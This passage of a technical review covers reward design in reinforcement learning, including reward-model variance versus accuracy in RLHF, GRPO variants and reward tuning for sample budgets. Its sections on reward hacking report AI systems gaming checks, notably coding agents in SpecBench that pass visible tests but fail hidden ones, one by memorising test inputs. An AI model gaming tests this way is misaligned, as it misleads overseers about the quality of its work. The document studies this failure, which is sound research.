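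Newer work applies the idea to humanoid robots. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a Unitree G1 to walk, and the policy performed better than one trained on a standard reward for following a reference motion. *Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to running on a treadmill and outdoors. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that optimising such a cost produces controllers that approach the target motion exponentially fast. These results concern stability and accuracy more than the number of training samples.

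### Did the true reward get a fair chance?

| Case | Knowledge in the training reward | Did the advantage last? | Comparison with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | A perturbed optimal driver | No | Only REINFORCE, with no head start from the driver |
| Two-level method | Hints and repeated tests on the true reward | Unknown | True reward alone missing from the main comparison |
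| Preferences, robot tasks | The true reward, through 1,400 labels | Small advantage | Possibly less exploration |
| Preferences, Enduro | People's sense of progress | Yes, against one algorithm | DQN did about as well |
| Lyapunov function, two-legged robot | A model of the robot | Yes, up to 1.2 million steps | Tuned discount factor, but no W |

The Lyapunov experiments are the strongest evidence, but even there the learner with the usual cost had no access to W. Westenbroek and colleagues could have given it W as a starting estimate of future costs, without changing the cost it trained on. That comparison would show how much of the saving comes from the changed reward and how much from the knowledge in W.

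## Does the same effect appear in training language models?

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt and the text so far. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a neural network called the *reward model* to people's choices between pairs of outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of simulated robots. The language model writes outputs for new prompts, the reward model gives each finished output a single score, and a policy-gradient algorithm trains the language model on these scores. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point. The reward model is the training reward, and the true reward is what people value in an output.

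Developers mostly judge reward models by how often they agree with people's choices. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement is not enough to judge them by. In its experiments, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster, for a while, than training on the true reward did.

### Accuracy and reward variance

The *accuracy* of a reward model is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Reward variance* measures how far apart it places the outputs that the language model is likely to write:

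**reward variance = 𝔼[(r(y) − r̄)²] = ½ 𝔼[(r(y) − r(y′))²]**

Here y and y′ are two outputs the language model writes independently for the same prompt, and r̄ is the average reward. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on how far apart they are. Variance also depends on the language model, because outputs it almost never writes barely affect it.

In an invented example, a model can give three answers to a prompt: a good one with probability 0.2, a mediocre one with probability 0.799 and gibberish with probability 0.001. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, and raising it makes that answer more probable. The policy gradient changes the number for answer y in proportion to π(y)[r(y) − r̄]. The last column shows how fast the true reward rises at the start of training.

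| Training reward | Good | Mediocre | Gibberish | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Flat reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| Misranked reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.640 | 0.102 |

The flat reward ranks everything correctly and uses the whole range from −1 to 1, but it spends nearly all of that range on an answer the model almost never gives. Progress is about 160 times slower than with the true reward. The misranked reward prefers gibberish to a mediocre answer, yet progress is twice as fast, because the gap between the two common answers is twice as wide. All three rewards have the same best answer, so none of them has any bias. (A learner with the true reward could get nearly the same speed by taking steps twice as large.)

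### Three theorems

The theory of Razin and colleagues assumes that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Their first theorem gives a minimum for the time it takes to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount:

**time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)**

The variance is averaged over the training prompts, using the starting model. The limit holds for both the true reward and the training reward. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

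Like the bounds on planning horizons, this bound gives the direction of the effect but not its size. C shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, which contributes a factor of about one in two million for outputs of up to 512 tokens.

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it within a fixed time. The accurate reward's scores all fall within a narrow band. The inaccurate one gives a single good output a score of 1 and puts the others near zero in the wrong order. Its errors do little harm because it still ranks a good output first. The fixed time is inversely proportional to that output's starting probability, which can be tiny for a long text.

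According to the third theorem, the best reward depends on the starting policy. Suppose two outputs are both good, and one reward favours the first while another favours the second. A model that almost never writes the first output learns quickly from the reward for the second and arbitrarily slowly from the reward for the first. The reverse is true for a model that almost never writes the second output. The proofs of the second and third theorems assume a policy with a separate number for every output, as in the example above, but no real language model has such a policy.

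Accuracy matters more in *best-of-N sampling*, where a model writes N outputs and a program returns the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal in this setting. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar contrast in practice. Its accuracy scores were a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, but a good score was necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF.

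### A learned reward that beat the true one

Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute to measure success, so they used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human judgement. They took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard data set for RLHF, using 33,135 to train reward models and the other 8,284 for reinforcement learning. The learner was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that had already had some supervised training.

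They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in how many of these pairs the learner had written and how many came from the data set. They also made a sixth, flattened reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 for half the prompts, which keeps the ranking of the outputs but removes nearly all the differences between their rewards.

| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's outputs | Accuracy on the data set's outputs |
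|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the learner | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, half from the learner | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, none from the learner | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, they rescaled each reward so that its variance over the outputs for all prompts together was 1. The figures in the table are therefore roughly the share of a reward's variance that lies between different answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts. For example, almost any answer to some questions scores well. These differences can't help the learner choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the training algorithm, RLOO, cancels them out by sampling two outputs for each prompt and using the reward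 of each as the baseline for the other.

The learner trained on each reward for six epochs, in three separate runs. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the learner's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, progress under the learned rewards levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could lower the true reward.

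This looks like a break-even budget. In their software, two epochs make one full pass through the prompts, so the lead lasted for roughly 8,284 prompts with two outputs each, or about 17,000 outputs. But that count excludes the outputs and true scores used to make the learned reward. The reward model with the highest variance was trained on one pair of outputs for each of 33,135 prompts, which took about 66,000 of the learner's outputs, all scored by ArmoRM. A designer with few outputs or true scores would probably do better to train on the true reward from the start. The learned reward makes more sense if it can be reused in many training runs.

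The correlations are also less solid than they look. They rest on six rewards, and the flattened one gave the learner almost no feedback on half its prompts. Four variations of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, gave weaker correlations between variance and the gain in true reward:

| Variation | Correlation for variance | For accuracy on the learner's outputs | For the average of variance and accuracy |
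|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Different stand-in for the true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Different rescaling of rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The average used accuracy on both kinds of outputs, and it predicted better than variance alone every time.

In a separate test, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six, and training with it always produced the largest rise in its own score. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, because it was the least accurate of the four on the language models' outputs. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the true reward is also high.

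The best reward model differed between the three language models with about one billion parameters, as the third theorem suggests it can. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for all three language models with about three billion parameters, although in one case all four reward models were nearly tied.

### Small gradients and noisy returns

In the control tasks, the main obstacles were late rewards and noisy returns. The theory of Razin and colleagues describes a different problem. Their learner has the exact gradient, as if it had unlimited samples at every step, but it still learns slowly because the gradient is small. It is limited by the number of updates, which amounts to a sample budget only because each update uses fresh outputs in practice. A long horizon does not contribute to the problem either, since the whole output gets one reward.

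Noise is also a problem in RLHF. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) considers long outputs with a single reward at the end, where the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed. These estimates get noisier as the variance of the reward grows. *S2T-RLHF* argues that the noise is worst for early tokens, but its formula alone doesn't show this. A more likely reason is that the final reward is hardest to predict at the beginning of an output.

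So high reward variance helps in one analysis and hurts in the other. The two analyses are compatible because doubling every reward doubles both the gradient and the noise in its estimate. The learner takes larger steps but is no better at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. Changing the learning rate also made no noticeable difference to the trends, which suggests that step size alone does not explain the advantage of the learned rewards.

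### When a mediocre answer gets in the way

Choosing a reward by its variance at the start of training can also lead to the wrong one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, studies what happens when a learner often writes mediocre outputs and rarely good ones.

Suppose a good output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.92, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.07. (The rewards come from a simulation, but the probabilities are invented.) Each output's update is proportional to how often the learner writes it, so the logit for the mediocre output rises 35 times as fast as the logit for the good one, and the good output becomes even rarer. Soon the learner writes almost nothing but the mediocre output, and learning stalls because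 its rewards are nearly all equal.

If the training reward for the mediocre output is −1 instead of 0.8, only the good output gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the good output is rare enough at the start. In the example, the altered reward starts with a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the true reward, so a designer who picked the reward with the higher initial variance would get slower training. The true reward's variance collapses only later.

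With a very small budget, though, a learner does better with the true reward. In the example, training on the altered reward lowers the true reward at first, because the learner gives up mediocre outputs before it has found good ones. The altered reward overtakes the true one later. The reverse happened with Pythia-2.8B, where the learned reward led early.

The result also depends on how similar the outputs are. If an update that favours the mediocre output also makes the good one more probable, the mediocre output may not hinder learning, and penalising it could prevent the learner from reaching the good one.

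Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the largest gain in true reward for each of four small language models. They changed the accuracy measure to ignore a mistake if every output that should have lost scores below the learner's current average, because the learner is already moving away from such outputs. The changed measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

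*R-Align* (2026) gives another example of how little accuracy can predict. Two reward models with similar benchmark scores were each used to train Qwen3-8B. One version kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed even though its training reward kept rising. A flat gradient can't explain that collapse, so this example isn't evidence for relying on variance instead.

### Raising the variance on purpose

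Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, took the advice of the first theorem literally. They worked with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output an *advantage*:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable. Before this step, the method of Yang and colleagues replaces the group's rewards with the set that has the highest possible variance. The new rewards must have the same mean, stay within the permitted range and not reverse the order of any two outputs. They take at most three different values. For example, if four equally probable outputs have rewards of 0.6, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

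In the language model experiment, Pythia was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with two different reward models. ArmoRM served as the true reward, and results were averaged over four runs. After the same number of steps, the adjusted rewards produced a clearly higher true reward than ordinary GRPO. The experiment did not include a learner trained on ArmoRM itself.

The theorem doesn't explain this gain well, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so removes any increase in scale. In the example, the advantages change from 1.41, 0.14, −0.14 and −1.41 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The method turns a reward difference of 0.02 between the second and third outputs into the full gap between 1 and −1, and ignores a difference of 0.09 between the first and second.

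*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) suggests why this could still speed up learning. It approximates the size of a group's gradient as proportional to the sum of the positive advantages. This sum is largest when half the outputs are equally far above the average and half equally far below. In the example, it rises from 1.55 to 2. The larger gradient helps only if the small differences in the reward model's scores, which the method magnifies, are accurate.

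### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so the model can be trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is close to the true reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always or never succeeds. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, leaves a factor of √(p(1 − p)) in the gradient. The model therefore learns little from problems that are very easy or very hard for it.

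In a finite group, the answers are often all right or all wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that if each answer is right with probability p, it takes 1/[p(1 − p)] − 1 answers on average to get at least one right answer and one wrong one.

| Chance of a correct answer | Reward variance | Groups of eight with no signal | Average answers until one is right and one is wrong |
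|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 10 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 100 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the range of useful prompts shrinks as the model improves. It recommends recording the share of groups whose rewards are all equal from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements still look normal.

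One remedy is to choose prompts by their reward variance, as *MMR1* (2025) does for models that reason about images and text. *MMR1* derives a counterpart to Razin and colleagues' first theorem, showing that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In its experiments, training reached the same performance faster with this method. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that results with dynamic sampling usually count only the learning steps, while there can be several times as many sampling steps, for example five times as many. The discarded answers also count toward a fixed sample budget.

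Later papers found other drawbacks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and it gives hard problems more attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on problems the model solves less than half the time, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in its experiments that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps and substantially increased the computation needed.

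*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews further remedies. One method predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before sampling. Another derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, so a group with equal rewards still produces an update, although that update doesn't come from the true reward.

A designer can also give partial credit, so that wrong answers can earn different rewards. Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One training reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the mediocre output, a response that meets just the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to meet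 both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

Partial credit sometimes worked better. In some cases with unequal starting chances, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit but failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also cite another group's experiment with a model that almost never gave a fully correct answer at first. That model did better with partial credit followed by the all-or-nothing reward than with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

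## When does a reward tuned to a budget do harm?

Whether partial credit helps a language model depends on what the model can already do. Other tuned rewards have the same weakness, because a designer fits them to one learner, one environment and one sample budget. If any of these changes, the tuned reward can do worse than the true one. It can also mislead people who take it as a description of what the expert wants.

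### More training

In the simple break-even model, adding samples never worsens the result of training on a tuned reward, so the only harm is a missed improvement.

With some flawed rewards, further training raises the training reward while the true reward falls. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a learner exploits the difference between the two rewards. Sorg and colleagues' tuned reward for the acrobot could be hacked this way, because a skilled enough learner might earn more of it by never finishing the task.

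Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the true reward can rise at first and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. Training moves the frequencies in the direction that raises the training reward fastest. But the frequencies have limits, and once training reaches a limit, it can only move along that limit, in a new direction that may lower the true reward.

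Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 2 × cleaning − noise. The designer takes noise as a sign that the vacuum is running, so the training reward is 2 × cleaning + noise. Cleaning can't exceed 1 and noise can't exceed 3. At first, the fastest way to raise the training reward is to add half a unit of noise for each unit of cleaning. After cleaning reaches its limit, only noise can increase.

| Stage of training | Cleaning | Noise | Training reward | True reward |
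|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Noise reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made training rewards by mixing the two in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The decline was less severe for short-sighted learners, which favours low discount factors. The percentage applies to random rewards, and a carefully tuned reward might fail more or less often. Their planner also knew the environment, and they varied how strongly it optimised, which is only a stand-in for the number of samples.

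Reward errors that do no harm in short training may do harm in longer training. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for outputs a language model rarely writes have little effect on the policy, but their guarantee weakens quickly with training time. In a simple version of their setting, the guarantee requires these outputs to be about 22,000 times rarer at the start for each extra unit of training time.

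### Is a more capable learner more dangerous?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the training reward must contain to keep the result above a safety threshold. Under their assumptions, the answer is at least

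**D / p bits**

Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. If the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated reward gives 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the training reward needs 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues find the amount prohibitive because they suppose that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes. They also assume that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other.

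The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some training reward and some limit on optimisation together beat every policy chosen without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The law resembles the break-even budget, since a flawed reward is useful only to a suitably limited learner. But the proof shows only that such a combination exists, not how large the gain is or how to find the right limit.

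These theorems cover rewards for outcomes. A reward for copying scores actions instead, so its bias can't grow with the learner's ability, whereas the bias of a reward for the acrobot's height could.

Recent experiments with coding agents partly contradict the idea that more capable learners do more harm. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but no model eliminated it. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Longer searches for a solution did not eliminate the gap either, and in several settings made the worst cases worse.

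Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. A weak model that honestly tries to combine the features and fails would produce the same gap, so the better results of stronger models may partly reflect skill. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the related models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and finds that reinforcement learning after the initial training is associated with substantially more hacking. A model's general ability and the amount of optimisation against a particular reward may therefore have opposite effects.

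### A new environment

A tuned reward that encodes the solution to one environment can do harm in a new one, because it still rewards the old solution rather than the aim that the true reward describes. In the worked example of the regulator, such a reward led to an infinite cost in one of the new systems. Other tuned rewards, such as the penalty for thirst, transfer well.

The size of such a penalty or bonus can still depend on the layout. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and train a learner on a version of the hungry-thirsty task. Booth and colleagues then checked whether the best policy under each reward performed as well as the best policy under the true reward. 83% of the rewards passed with food and water in adjacent corners,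 but only 47% passed with them in opposite corners.

One participant's reward function gave −0.05 when the learner was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. By a rough calculation, a learner that travels between food and water three steps apart earns about 0.55 per step, slightly more than if it stayed at the water and drank, which earns at most 0.5. When food and water are nine steps apart, travelling earns only about 0.35 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

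Most participants (83%) designed their reward by ranking how good each state was, without working out how the rewards would add up over many steps. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

### A new learner

Booth and colleagues also tested how well a reward carries over from one learner to another. They trained learners on thousands of rewards for the hungry-thirsty task and ranked the rewards by the true reward earned during training. They then compared the rankings between settings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

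| Change of learner | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C (two policy-gradient algorithms) | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Noise probably lowers these correlations, because each score averages only ten runs. Repeated tests of extreme cases show that some differences are real. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 new runs with this reward, Q-learners earned a true reward of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Another reward initially scored 232,055 with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the scores were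 closer, at about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, as expected for a case chosen because it was extreme.

For both PPO and A2C, the true reward was the best of the 107 candidates. A designer who tuned a reward for DDQN and then switched to PPO might have done better without any tuning.

In the study with human designers, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards by Booth and colleagues' definition, meaning they rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The definition is lenient, since a participant may never have intended to use that algorithm. But 97% of the participants altered the true reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from it.

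A learned reward can fail with a new learner even when that learner uses the same algorithm as the first. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to preferences between clips. A first learner trained on the reward as it changed and supplied new clips. They then froze the reward and trained a new learner on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, training the first learner for more steps, up to 8 million, improved its own performance but worsened the new learner's.

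McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first learner produces mostly good clips, so the fitted reward contains little information about how a new learner, which starts out behaving badly, can improve. They did not find a significant effect of this kind in their small grid tasks, but they did find a different problem. The reward network sometimes gave very high rewards to places the first learner had rarely visited, and new learners went there. Averaging five networks solved this problem in the grid they tested, and every new learner then did at least as well as the first one.

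Such failures matter for Damiani and colleagues' method, which never trains a learner on the reward it produces. A designer would have to do that separately to check for them.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact condition for when a substitute reward helps one kind of learner. This learner improves by imitating those of its own runs that count as successes. If the designer replaces the true definition of success with another one, the improvement in each state changes by a factor of

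**√(I₂ / I₁) × correlation**

I₁ and I₂ measure how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success under the true and substitute definitions, respectively. The correlation measures how well the two definitions agree about which actions are better than average. If I₂ is four times I₁, the substitute helps as long as the correlation is above 0.5. These quantities depend on the current policy, so a substitute that helps one learner may hinder another, or the same learner later in training.

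### Is a tuned reward evidence of what the expert wants?

In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best training reward for a life of medium length heavily penalised fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. Someone who saw only the training reward would conclude that the designer wanted the learner to avoid fish. A tuned discount factor can be just as misleading. A discount factor of 0 in the regulator does not mean the expert ignores the future, because the Q-function already includes it.

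The same problem arises when a program infers the reward from demonstrations. Suppose two rewards explain an expert's behaviour equally well and the program picks the one that is easier to learn from. It would pick that one whichever reward the expert had, so the choice is not evidence of what the expert values. A program that accepts bias to save samples may even pick a reward that explains the behaviour less well. Its answer can also change when the sample budget changes, even if the expert's goals stay the same.

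*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* takes a similar view. It shows that a substitute reward must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise, and suggests treating rewards from inverse reinforcement learning as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications.

A designed reward can still contain some information about the designer's aims. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer the true reward from the training reward and the environment for which the designer wrote it. They assume that

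**P(training reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the resulting behaviour)**

A designer is more likely to choose a training reward that produces good behaviour in the original environment. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the original environment, so the robot is uncertain what reward lava should have. It then plans for the worst of several plausible rewards and avoids the lava. In simulated tests, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. However, such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

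The inference depends on how the designer expected the robot to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expected a nearly optimal planner. They point out that Singh and colleagues studied a limited learner, whereas their own method is meant for a fallible designer. If a designer tuned the reward to help a limited learner learn quickly, assuming a nearly optimal planner can lead to the wrong conclusion.

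An invented version of the fishing task shows how much this matters. The designer either values or dislikes fish and can choose between a reward that favours fish and one that penalises them. The table gives the true return for each combination.

| Designer's true preference | Training reward | Good planner | Learner with a short life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values fish | Favours fish | 5 | 1 |
| Values fish | Penalises fish | 2 | 2 |
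| Dislikes fish | Favours fish | −5 | −1 |
| Dislikes fish | Penalises fish | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the designer chose to penalise fish, β is 1, and both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand. If we assume a good planner, the probability that the designer values fish drops from 50% to about 5%. If we assume the short-lived learner, it drops only to 43%, so the penalty is weak evidence about the designer's preference.

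The formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can accommodate a limited learner, but the person making the inference would need to know much more, including the learner's algorithm, starting policy, discount factor and sample budget. They would also need to know which rewards the designer considered, and whether the designer cared about the final policy or about all the reward earned during training. The computation would be heavier too, because the original method solves a planning problem for each candidate reward, and this version would have to simulate many training runs for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test such a case.

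Tuning a reward to a budget makes little sense when a program has inferred that reward from demonstrations. One approximation converts the training reward back into imaginary demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. At best, this would recover the information in the original demonstrations, so it would be better to start with those.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

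Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This keeps readers from confusing the two, and it lets the designer score the learner by the true reward and keep the best policy found so far. In Mountain Car, this scoring need not require extra samples, because the designer can score the attempts the learner makes anyway. Scoring takes a lot of work when people have to judge every run, and it may be impossible when the designer is using inverse reinforcement learning because nobody can write down the true reward. Booth and colleagues did not test the recommendation as a safeguard, but Marco and colleagues followed the same principle when they tuned their pole-balancing robot and scored every trial by the true cost.

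Karwowski and colleagues tested a stopping rule that does not need the true reward. It requires only an upper limit on the angle between the true and training rewards, which measures how differently they weight the frequencies of actions. Training stops when the gain in training reward per unit of change in the frequencies falls below

**sin(angle) × length of the training reward**

In the cleaning example, the angle is about 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The gain per unit falls from 2.24 to 1, below the threshold, when cleaning reaches its limit, so the rule stops training at the best point. But it would stop at the same point if the true reward were 2 × cleaning + 0.5 × noise, and the robot would miss 1.25 of a possible 3.5. In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer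 underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

Potential-based shaping avoids bias, even after extra training or in a new environment, but it can slow learning. In the robot tasks of Cheng and colleagues, soft actor-critic did worse with this shaping than with the original reward. They suggest this is partly because the algorithm is sensitive to the changed scale of the rewards.

Their own method fades out the added reward and raises the discount factor as data accumulate. In their ten-state chain, the right policy becomes optimal again as λ approaches 1, even with a bad guess. The robot experiments do not show how much the fading contributes. The best schedule for Hopper hardly changed λ, so these experiments are better evidence for starting with a shorter horizon than for lengthening it later. The language-model experiment tests switching rewards more directly, because it gave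 partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards.

A designer can also retune the reward for each new learner or budget, as Sorg did successfully in the fishing task, but every search takes many simulated lives. McKinney and colleagues recommend a less demanding test, which is to freeze the reward, train several new learners on it and score them by the true reward. On a real robot, even this test could use more samples than the tuned reward saves.
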